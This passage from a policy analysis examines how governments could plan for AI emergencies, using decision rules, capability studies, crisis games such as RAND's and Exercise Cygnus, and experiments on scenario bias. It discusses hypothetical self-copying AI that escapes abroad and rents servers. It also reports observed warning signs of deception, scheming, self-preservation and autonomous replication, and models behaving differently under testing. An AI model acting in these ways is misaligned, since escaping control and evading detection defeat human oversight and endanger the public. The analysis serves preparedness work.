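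The rule requires no probabilities, but its answer depends heavily on which scenarios the planners include. Without Take-Off, the largest regrets would be £8bn, £1bn and £10bn, and ministers would choose the lead body. If Take-Off is included, they would buy containment even if they thought that scenario had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The answer also depends on how well containment works. If it reduced the loss in Take-Off only to £135bn, the lead body would have the smallest maximum regret. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who doubt that anyone could stop a superintelligence once it had escaped, might consider even that figure optimistic.

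Ministers can instead ask how likely Take-Off must be for each option to have the lowest expected loss. If Slow Burn is ten times as likely as Transformation Economy, the average loss without Take-Off is £1.82bn for doing nothing, £2bn for the lead body and £10.36bn for containment. Let p be the probability of Take-Off. If Take-Off happens, the lead body saves £60bn compared with doing nothing, so it is the better choice when 60p > 0.18(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.3 per cent. Containment saves a further £80bn, so it is better than the lead body when 80p > 8.36(1 − p), or when p is above about 9.5 per cent.

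An official who gives Take-Off a 1 per cent chance and one who gives it 8 per cent should therefore both choose the lead body. They need to agree only that the probability lies between 0.3 and 9.5 per cent. The lower threshold isn't very sensitive to the invented figures. If the lead body saved £10bn in Take-Off instead of £60bn, it would rise to 1.8 per cent. The case for containment is more open to dispute, because many informed people would disagree about whether the probability of Take-Off is above 9.5 per cent.

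### Robust Decision Making

Three options and three worlds fit in a small table, but a real decision may involve dozens of uncertain factors. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for such cases called Robust Decision Making. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then look for conditions the failures share, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. Finally, they show decision-makers what the improved plan would cost in futures where it proved unnecessary.

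For the self-copying AI, analysts could vary how fast the copies spread, how many run abroad, how long the developer takes to recognise its own software, and how many hosting companies cooperate. Suppose the plan fails in 2,000 of 10,000 runs, and in nearly all of those failures, most copies are abroad and the developer takes more than two days to recognise its software. Ministers would learn that they need agreements with foreign governments and a faster way to identify the software. They couldn't conclude that the plan has a 20 per cent chance of failing, because nobody has estimated how likely each run is.

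Related methods already influence American defence planning, bank supervision and Dutch flood defences, according to Mengesha and colleagues. But engineers understand rivers far better than anyone understands an escaped AI. If a model assumes that the AI can't persuade a person to help it, running the model more times won't reveal that the plan is vulnerable to such persuasion.

### Preparing in stages

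Ministers could also start with the lead body and add containment later. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed this idea in 2013 as dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners map out possible sequences of measures and estimate when each measure would stop being good enough. They also agree on which observable events, called signposts, will lead them to revise the plan or start the next preparation. A flood authority might raise a dyke now, reserve land for a barrier, and begin building it when the sea reaches an agreed level, set low enough to leave time for construction.

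In the invented example, waiting for a signpost would cost only £1bn in Slow Burn. In Take-Off, the loss would be £60bn if the signpost came in time to build containment and £140bn if it came too late. Assuming a 20 per cent chance of Take-Off and no false alarms, waiting has a lower expected loss than building containment at once only if the warning has at least a 58 per cent chance of coming in time. That is a demanding threshold if the capability takes four years to build. Ministers could improve the chance that a warning comes in time by doing the slow, cheap parts early, such as drafting the law.

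*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests seven indicators to watch, including manipulation, deception and "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its developer's. These are too vague to serve as signposts by themselves. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had already seen warning signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models by 2025. A government that had promised to act when a model deceived someone would have had to act already, or explain why that case didn't count. A more usable signpost would be a finding by the AI Security Institute that a model can rent a server, pay for it and start a working copy of itself in at least half of 100 attempts.

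An if-then commitment attaches a specific action to such a threshold. AI companies have voluntarily committed that if a model shows a defined dangerous capability, they will add certain safeguards or stop. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the idea was first proposed for states. They argue that well before a threshold is crossed, states need to decide who will act and with what authority, money and expertise.

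The companies' thresholds differ, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Their testing schedules also varied in 2025. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned to retest their models after two-, four- and sixfold increases in effective computing power, respectively. Competition also weakens the companies' promises. Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do.

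A government could be just as tempted to move a threshold once a model reached it. Parliament could make that harder by requiring the institute to report within a week that a model has crossed a threshold, and requiring the minister to either start the agreed preparation or publicly explain why not.

Hastings-Woodhouse works out a more detailed version for a hypothetical US government project to build AGI. Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for pausing, to leave time for a decision. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Urgent reports could work like CRITIC, an American system for intelligence warnings that dates from 1959. In its first year,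 CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This design assumes that the government runs the project and can monitor its work. A government that relies on private developers would first need a legal right to the same reports.

### The American planning scenarios

Ministers still need a list of preparations to choose from. In capability-based planning, officials derive that list by asking what the government would need to be able to do in each scenario. In the 2000s the US Department of Homeland Security used 15 National Planning Scenarios to produce a Target Capabilities List for the whole country.

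Twelve of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which Mengesha and colleagues say skewed the list towards that threat. A capability useful only against terrorists would have helped in 80 per cent of the scenarios, while one useful only in natural disasters would have helped in at most 20 per cent, regardless of how often attacks or disasters happened. The scenarios also stayed the same for years while the threats changed.

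### A pilot for AI

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of skew in a pilot study of AI emergencies. They chose three axes for each of four classes of threat. The "legitimacy" axis, for example, has an actor with authority to use the AI in that way at one end and an actor without it at the other.

| Threat | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated or widespread? Is the harm tangible or intangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
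| Concentration of power | Is the outcome intended? Is the actor authorised? Does AI act alone, or does a person approve the decisive step? |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Is the outcome intended? Is the actor authorised? Is access concentrated or widespread? |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Is the outcome intended? Is access concentrated or widespread? Does AI act alone, or does a person approve the decisive step? |

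Three axes with two ends each give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. If several fitted, they took the most severe. Four classes should therefore produce 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The team defined a government capability as an action applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "compute", for instance, means being able to cut off the computers an AI runs on. This produced 65 capabilities, but the team had time to rate only 13 of them, each at most twice.

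A rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates. A capability is applicable if the scenario creates a need for it. It is deployable if a competent government could improvise it in time. It is necessary if the response would fail without it and nothing else could take its place. The rater then scores effectiveness from 1 (no real difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis), and harmful side effects from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger). Raters write down their reasons before they score.

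They also have to decide when the government would use the capability. They choose the first moment in the story when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target.

In the self-copying AI scenario, one possible preparation is a power to order hosting companies to switch off machines. The government would need this power as soon as the first copy starts running, but wouldn't know that until the developer identifies its software two days later. An order at that point would reach copies at home but not those abroad, so a rater might score its effectiveness at 2. If some of the machines also served hospitals, the side effects might score 2 as well. The power is necessary if companies won't act without an order, but it isn't deployable, because passing a law takes far longer than the crisis lasts.

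Ministers can then apply whichever decision rule suits their aims. Each rule measures the share of scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions. The last column shows whether the shutdown power would meet those conditions in the self-copying scenario, given the scores above.

| Rule | Conditions | Shutdown power |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, side effects at most 2 | Yes |
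| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, side effects at most 2 | No |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, side effects 1 | No |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, threat to humanity's existence | Only if the AI threatens humanity |

Coordination, meaning both mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If a larger study confirms this result, ministers could begin with coordination before agreeing on how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist. Neither step would cost much. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think-tank, which found that governments built such networks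 during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic rather than beforehand.

The results were very different under the "decisive only" rule. Mobilising institutions met the rule's conditions in just 4 per cent of scenarios, because coordination helps in most crises but rarely stops one. Containing an AI system already in use met the conditions in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability.

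The raters thought a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. They also judged up to 12 indispensable in loss-of-control scenarios, but far fewer in biological ones, where existing health institutions could do more. The gap between what governments would need and what they could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. This fits official preparations so far, which are most developed for pandemics and cyberattacks.

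Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific ranking as tentative, and they are right to. Four people did all the rating, and their judgements are informed guesses where no government has ever acted. The worst-case results rest on just seven scenarios. Rating every capability against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments from each rater. The team tested whether AI models could do some of the rating, but says experts would first have to check the models' ratings. The results also show only what a government would need, not what any particular government already has or when it should start building the rest.

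### What Britain already checks

Britain's National Capabilities Assessment could show what capabilities the government already has. In it, officials examine whether the government could cope with the emergencies it plans for. The assessment tests 23 response capabilities against reasonable worst cases, according to the Cabinet Office's 2026 report on the Resilience Action Plan. The results are internal, and the report says only that the government is addressing the "systemic findings".

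The assessment is one of three layers of checking in the Cabinet Office's original 2025 plan. Each department first tests its own preparations, and the Cabinet Office then reviews capabilities across government through the assessment. The third layer is internal audit, which the government had only begun to develop. For that layer, a new team in the Government Office for Science challenged the 2026 assessment, the first formal challenge to the assessment.

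The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted an independent body, set up by law, to judge whether the country was prepared. Ministers rejected this because they thought the government had to remain responsible for its own plans. They chose panels of outside experts instead and ran a pilot in December 2025.

These checks can be thorough and still miss an AI emergency. If no worst case involves software that copies itself abroad, officials can confirm that their emergency communications are good without asking whether anyone could get the copies switched off. Mengesha and colleagues propose adding AI scenarios to the existing assessment, which would be much quicker than creating a new one. But they found that no British body is responsible for working out which capabilities AI emergencies require across departments.

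The plan for a national power cut shows how much detail an AI plan would need. The energy department would work with the electricity system operator to restore power, and other departments would deal with the effects on their own sectors, such as health and education. The Cabinet Office would coordinate them, keep ministers informed and send an alert to people's phones telling them to listen to Radio 2 or Radio 4. For the most serious risks, planning documents give thresholds at which the Cabinet Office takes over the response.

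This system relies on a lead department that already knows the sector and its companies. The science and technology department was the obvious candidate for AI, but Burnham broke it up, and his AI Taskforce has a different remit.

### Plans for losing control

Researchers' plans for loss of control are further along than those governments have published. Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND, divide the problem into detection, escalation and containment. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests, and models may behave differently when they are being tested. Escalation is difficult because companies and governments have not agreed on when an incident becomes an emergency. Containment may fail if the AI has already gained control of significant resources, and ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough. Somani and colleagues recommend shared definitions, mandatory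 reporting, protection for whistleblowers, regular exercises and containment measures that developers can apply quickly.

RAND followed this in October 2025 with an outline for a response plan by Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues. Mengesha and colleagues say it covers loss of control in depth but doesn't address the other threats. This is a fair description of its scope but not much of a criticism, because a plan has to be specific for someone to follow it in an emergency.

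RAND's earlier advice on cyberattacks suggests how to write a plan. In *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents*, Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues recommend starting with a core team that includes a lead organisation. The team gathers information on the threats, sets objectives, develops possible courses of action, drafts the plan and looks for ways it could fail. Afterwards, people have to train with the plan and keep it up to date. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) urge governments to decide now how they will make decisions about AI-enabled attacks, even though nobody knows exactly what such attacks will involve or when they will come.

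The government's early response depends on somebody reporting the incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would then coordinate containment if necessary, though many reports would concern near misses that need none. But the 24 hours start only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to link it to its own agents, so it could have waited until the tenth day to report it and still met the deadline. Requiring companies to keep good records of what their agents do might save more time than a shorter deadline.

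Players in four RAND exercises about a massive cyberattack by AI agents made similar requests, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) collected in *Infinite Potential*. The players wanted experts who could analyse an AI model quickly, a way to shut down selected machines, communications that the AI could not have compromised, backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China. They also wanted to know what else a shutdown would damage.

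That last request affects whether a government would use its other capabilities at all. Ministers who believe a shutdown might leave hospitals without medicines will hesitate, perhaps until it is too late. Stockpiles and manual backups can therefore speed up containment and reduce the harm if it fails.

### Hidden weights

Planners who refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios can still end up weighting them by how many versions of each they include. Suppose a library contains 20 versions of Slow Burn, two of Transformation Economy and one of Take-Off, with the same invented losses as before. Over all 23 scenarios, the lead body has the lowest total loss, at £184bn against £288bn for containment. If planners add two more versions of Take-Off, containment has the lowest total, at £408bn against £464bn for the lead body. The result changes because Take-Off has gone from 4 per cent of the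 library to 12 per cent, even though nothing about the world has changed.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that, with no explicit weights, "library composition becomes the implicit weighting". Their axes make these weighting choices visible but don't remove them. Because every combination of axis values should get one scenario, AI has begun to improve itself in about half of their loss-of-control cases, and a seizure of power counts about as much as a cyberattack. Many experts would reject both weights as probabilities. The preference for severe scenarios tilts the results further towards extreme harm.

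Minimax regret avoids part of this, since adding a second copy of Take-Off doesn't change any preparation's largest regret. But including Take-Off at all can decide the result. A better check is to repeat the calculation with several sets of weights, including those of people who think the danger is exaggerated, and see which preparations stay near the top. In the example, the lead body stays near the top over a wide range of probabilities, while containment does not.

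### Capabilities that fit no crisis

A government can also prepare too broadly and end up with capabilities that lack a feature a particular crisis requires. One participant in an exercise described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* thought it seemed impossible to write a plan for responding comprehensively to every possible threat. British pandemic planning failed in the opposite way, by concentrating on influenza.

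In the RAND exercises, for example, players who thought China had launched the cyberattack considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, such as around Taiwan. Players who thought a rogue AI was responsible wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both. If a lead body couldn't identify the attacker, good coordination might only help it carry out the wrong response more efficiently.

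Smith and colleagues found some measures that players wanted regardless of who was to blame. These included stronger defences for essential infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plans for disabling dangerous robots and drones. These measures are a sensible place to start, but some require skills and legal powers that a coordinating body would not have by itself.

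The pilot's results show why a government can't rely on only the top-ranked capabilities. If a loss-of-control crisis requires 12 capabilities and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all 12 work is only 28 per cent. A government that bought only the top three could hold effective meetings about the crisis but could not switch off the AI. With a limited budget, it could instead choose one demanding scenario from each class, identify everything a successful response would need, and use the ranking to decide what to build first.

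## What crisis games and experiments show

A response plan can have gaps that go unnoticed until the people named in it try to follow it. The usual way to check for them is a tabletop exercise, in which a facilitator describes an invented crisis in stages. Players take on official roles and discuss what they would do, without sending real orders or switching off real machines.

In an exercise on the self-copying AI, the facilitator might begin by announcing that a foreign hosting company has questioned some odd payments. The player leading the response wants to call the developer, so the facilitator asks which number she would call and who would answer at two in the morning. Later the facilitator reports that copies are running in four countries, and the players have to decide again what to do. Notetakers write down each decision and each question nobody could answer. Afterwards the players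 discuss what they would do differently, and the organisers turn the notes into a list of gaps.

Somebody also has to decide what the players' choices lead to. The organisers can write the next stage beforehand, so that nothing the players do changes it, or a facilitator can rule on whether each action works, sometimes with help from a panel of judges called a white cell. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes formats ranging from decision games that take an hour or two, through tabletop exercises, to full-scale wargames that can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Longer games produce more detailed results, but few ministers could spare a week to play one.

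### RAND's Day After AGI games

RAND runs a series of AI exercises on a platform it calls Infinite Potential. Each lasts two hours and typically has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In many games, players act as senior members of the US National Security Council and agree on advice for the president. Rich Girven, one of the researchers behind the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

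RAND's reports on individual scenarios and groups of scenarios cover fewer games than that.

| Subject | Games | The crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 4 | Rogue AI agents carry out a huge cyberattack and spread worldwide |
| Rival AGI projects | 6 | China announces a $200bn AGI project, and an American company claims to have AGI already |
| AI-made virus | 10 | An accidental release causes a pandemic |
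| Societal warfare | 7 | A Chinese influence campaign exploits American anger about AI and escalates to physical attacks |
| Economic disruption | 26 | Two scenarios about the effects of AI on the economy and society |
| Mixed | 26 | Five scenarios, including ones on cyber surprise and on energy in Europe and Korea |
| Europe | 17 | Games played in Europe or set there |

These add up to 96, but there were probably fewer separate games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers games from April 2025 to May 2026, some of which used a scenario called Business and Civil Society. RAND's mixed report uses the same scenario and covers June 2025 to February 2026. It also includes games that used a European Energy scenario, which may appear again in RAND's European report, covering October 2025 to February 2026. A worry that appears in two of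 these reports may therefore have come from a single group of players.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading around the world, and have started taking over factories. Smith and colleagues report that all four groups wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could. The groups also didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive action, even if disruptive.

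Once the groups knew the attacker was an AI, they all wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In the two games where players discussed advice to the public, they disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought an attack on this scale called for it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

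In the societal-warfare games, China spreads messages that exploit anger about job losses and AI safety before the physical attacks on AI infrastructure begin. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes players struggling to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage in time to respond. State and local officials might have to deal with the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. Players also thought the Chinese messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies. This is a guess about the public by former officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, so a survey would test it better.

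In nearly every economic game, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond. They expected income tax revenue to fall just as demand for public spending rose. They also worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. RAND recommends that lawmakers approve emergency spending powers in advance, to take effect when job losses cross a set threshold, which is a form of signpost. But players invited to discuss an AI economic crisis are bound to worry about jobs, so their views on which public systems would fail first are more informative than their agreement that the danger is serious. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from these games, which adds another possible source of error, although it checked the results for accuracy.

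### A race played 43 times

In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018, players help cause the crisis rather than responding to one that has already begun, as RAND's players do. Four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies, compete to develop advanced AI. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then resolves all the choices at once. The teams move through a fixed "technology tree" that sets out which advances depend on which, and they spend a budget along with soft, hard and cyber power.

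Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the game's three senior facilitators what they had learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The facilitators recalled that races were destabilising and that teams often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. They also recalled that cybersecurity was critical and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the direction of AI development.

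Three of the four people who wrote the paper had also developed the game, and the paper's results come from facilitators' memories of what players did. The rules also build in some of the conclusions. One of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and it starts from conditions that resemble a race, so it can't show that governments and companies will race. But how agreements break down in repeated games may be informative. If teams often cheated because nobody could check their research, for example, a diplomat drafting a real treaty would have good reason to start with inspection.

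### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies have also begun to rehearse for a catastrophe, although the published accounts mostly concern its political aftermath. Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios in which the public and politicians revolt after a major AI incident (reprinted in Ya Libnan, *AI companies plot "the day after"*, 2026). The executives thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. They planned mainly to educate members of Congress so that the companies could influence the laws that followed.

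Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. That forecast will be easier to check than most once "major" is defined. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Some security specialists think the industry exaggerates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called that warning "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

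A company that prepares only for criticism from legislators may still be unable to tell a government at night whether a rogue program is its own. Joint exercises with the government would test this by having an official call the company's emergency number and asking its engineers to identify a software sample from their records. They would also show the company what the government can't do, which may be more useful for lawmaking than a briefing to Congress.

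### What a game can establish

One exercise is enough to reveal a gap if the right people take part. In the Cook Islands, officials tested a newly drafted pandemic plan against an influenza that began in cats overseas. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that participants struggled to work out whether the animal health or human health authorities would coordinate the early response. The planners could see that their plan left this unclear without knowing how likely cat influenza was. Richard Clarke's Learjet exercise revealed a similar gap.

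Findings about missing contacts and unclear powers depend on what the players know. If the head of a national cyber agency doesn't know whom to call at an AI company, the contact is probably missing, but if a law student playing that role doesn't know, somebody in the real agency might. Of the 50 players in RAND's loss-of-control games, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. In the third game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Their requests are a useful list of questions for the government to answer, but weaker evidence that it has no answers.

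The loss-of-control games are also weaker evidence of slow attribution than they seem, because the organisers decided in advance that players would not learn who was responsible until the second stage. Early identification is still valuable, however long it would really take, because players wanted very different responses to China and to a rogue AI.

The small number of games also limits what they can show. If RAND had chosen its four groups at random from all the officials who might handle such a crisis, and all four had asked for the same capability, the true share of groups that would ask for it could still be as low as 47 per cent. At that share, four random groups would all ask for it about 5 per cent of the time. RAND chose its players for their experience and interest in the subject, so its games are weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

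Crisis games cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. Every run of the loss-of-control scenario included a cyberattack because RAND wrote one into it. Researchers would learn more about how people discuss cyberattacks by running it hundreds more times, but they would learn nothing about how often AI agents will launch them.

A game also cannot easily show what real officials would do. Players have no careers or elections at stake, and they know the crisis will end in two hours. They may also agree too easily. Two wargame researchers at RAND Europe wrote in The Conversation that participants in a game about regulating AI in health care typically reached consensus within minutes. Real regulators would have to consider hospitals, companies and patients who could take them to court.

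Some experimental evidence suggests that role-play can predict decisions. Kesten Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) used eight real conflicts whose outcomes participants did not know. Students who acted out the parties' roles correctly predicted the decision in 62 per cent of 105 forecasts. Game theory experts, who analysed the conflicts without acting them out, did no better than students using their own judgement. So interaction between players can reveal something that analysis misses. But those conflicts had human parties with known interests, and forecasters chose from a short list of possible decisions. No comparable set of AI emergencies exists to test whether the result carries over.

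RAND plans to give future players capabilities that earlier groups lacked, such as rapid attribution, to see whether they help. If RAND gave them to randomly chosen groups, it could begin to measure how they affect players' decisions.

### Exercise Cygnus

An exercise can reveal gaps, but someone still has to close them. In Exercise Cygnus, more than 950 people from British government departments, the health service, local emergency planning groups and six prisons rehearsed an influenza pandemic over three days in October 2016. It was a command post exercise, so participants worked where they would in a real emergency, phoned and emailed each other, and attended meetings in real time. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, before a vaccine was available. In it, up to half the population would fall ill, and between 200,000 and 400,000 people could die. Ministers chaired two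 of the four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) concluded that Britain's command structures were sound, but that its plans, policies and capabilities were inadequate for a severe pandemic. Nobody had an overview of all the plans. Some organisations named in the national strategy no longer existed, and some procedures existed only in the memories of staff who had worked on the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Local officials doubted that social care could support the patients hospitals planned to discharge. Participants also discussed mass burials and rationing treatment with little evidence of how the public would react.

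A rehearsal can find problems that a desk review might miss. In a pandemic exercise, local groups relied on specialists, for example to manage large numbers of deaths. That worked with eight groups taking part, but in a real pandemic every area would need the same specialists at once.

After Cygnus showed that emergency changes to the law would help, officials drafted a pandemic bill, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal later drew staff away from pandemic planning. Public Health England's report had also advised the government to consider reviewing its 2011 pandemic strategy. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the government did not update the strategy before Covid-19 and still had not done so when the Inquiry reported.

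The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* reports that ministers accepted all 22 recommendations from the exercise and that the government has "taken forward" actions on every one. Taking an action forward doesn't mean finishing it, so this can be true even though the strategy never changed. A better record would list, for each recommendation, the person responsible, the deadline, and the evidence that the gap had closed.

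Secrecy made the follow-up harder. Peters reported in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* that the Inquiry heard Whitehall had kept the lessons from local government, though many of them concerned social care, which councils are responsible for. Public Health England signed off its report in July 2017, nearly nine months after the exercise, and the public version dates from 2020, after the pandemic arrived.

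*Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* suggests that exercises like Cygnus may also have reinforced officials' narrow focus on influenza. But Britain had held a coronavirus exercise, Alice, in February 2016. It produced recommendations on quarantine and protective equipment, both of which became urgent in 2020. So a wider range of scenarios would not have been enough unless someone acted on the results.

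The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1* (2024), each government involved in any civil emergency exercise would publish a report within three months and an action plan within six. The Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* makes an exception for national security. Ministers could easily use that exception for an exercise on AI-enabled cyberattacks, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. They could still publish the number of unfinished recommendations and give the full list to a parliamentary committee.

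### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

Cygnus had no comparison group, so it can't show whether taking part improved people's decisions in 2020. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on the narrower question of how working with scenarios changes people's judgement. Some found that scenarios make people more open to uncertainty, while others found that they make people too ready to believe a good story.

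Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the second effect in 1982 with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then be suspended. An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension alone. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. The invasion gave analysts a reason for the break in relations, which made it seem more than three times as likely.

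An increase of that size could change a government's decision. In the invented example of British preparations, an official who started with a 4 per cent chance of Take-Off and read a vivid account of it might move to 13 per cent, above the 9.5 per cent threshold for building full containment. An official who moved from 1 per cent to 3 per cent would still choose the cheaper lead body. Preparations that make sense over a wide range of probabilities are therefore also safer choices for people who have just read a scenario.

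People also make the opposite mistake of neglecting possibilities that nobody has spelled out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with diagrams of reasons why a car might not start. Some participants saw a diagram with several major causes removed, and should have moved the probability of those causes to "all other problems". Based on the estimates of people who saw the full diagram, that category should have risen to about 47 per cent, but participants gave it 14 per cent. A risk assessment that puts AI loss of control under "other technological failures" could lead readers to underestimate its probability in the same way.

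Listing the missing possibilities helps with this, but it can go too far. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts and other participants considered the futures of Canada and Japan. They judged the probability of broad outcomes, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying, and then worked through more detailed ways each could happen. As they did, their probabilities rose until those of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The exercises most affected the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and had generally been the better forecasters. Foxes could imagine how almost any scenario might happen, so they rated too many scenarios as too likely.

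Suppose an official starts with a 20 per cent chance that an AI system will escape its developer by 2030 and an 80 per cent chance that none will. She then splits escape into three routes, and gives theft 10 per cent, human error 15 per cent and the system's own actions 15 per cent. After thinking about the ways developers could keep control, she raises the chance of no escape to 85 per cent, which brings her total to 125 per cent. Dividing everything by 1.25 makes the figures add up to 100 per cent and puts the chance of escape at 32 per cent. But that is still well above her original 20 per cent, and the arithmetic doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

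People who give a range for an uncertain quantity, such as next year's oil price, usually make it too narrow. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker, a scholar of decision-making, reported experiments in which working with scenarios led participants to widen their ranges. He argued that scenarios use one bias, the appeal of a detailed story, to counter another, overconfidence. Wider ranges are better only up to a point, since a forecast that AGI will arrive between next year and the year 3000 is probably right but too vague to help anyone plan.

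Evidence on actual decisions is more limited. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested management students in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013). Scenario planning improved the students' decisions and reduced the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same result is described as a gain or a loss. But students working on a case have less to lose than ministers, and may be more willing to change their minds.

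Shardul Phadnis and colleagues worked with experienced transport planners in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015). After considering a scenario, the planners judged an investment more favourably if it did well in that future and less favourably if it did badly. After using several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments. This suggests that a single scenario can bias a decision towards investments that suit the future its writers chose. Using several seems to encourage the robust choices that planners want, though flexibility has drawbacks.

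Having more than one scenario doesn't always help. In an experiment by Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal (2019), participants forecast demand for products and decided how much to produce. Those given an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario in addition to past sales made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. They seemed to focus on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discount the other. Similarly, an official who has just read about an AI agent breaking into a company might pay attention only to the Take-Off scenario in a government's set.

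The experiments are more consistent than they first appear. Working through a possibility usually makes it seem more likely, which helps people who had ignored a real danger and misleads people who were already giving it enough weight. People may also choose which scenario to work through, according to the Goodwin study. Nobody knows the correct probability of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can say whether an official who becomes more worried after an exercise has corrected a mistake or made one. The exercise can still reveal practical problems, such as an emergency number that doesn't work.

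### Safeguards that researchers have tested

The simplest tested safeguard is to make people explain more than one outcome. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found in three experiments that participants who explained two possible outcomes made less biased judgements than those who explained one. Participants had to find the second outcome plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first. An exercise on a rogue AI could therefore include a believable scenario in which the developer quickly regains control.

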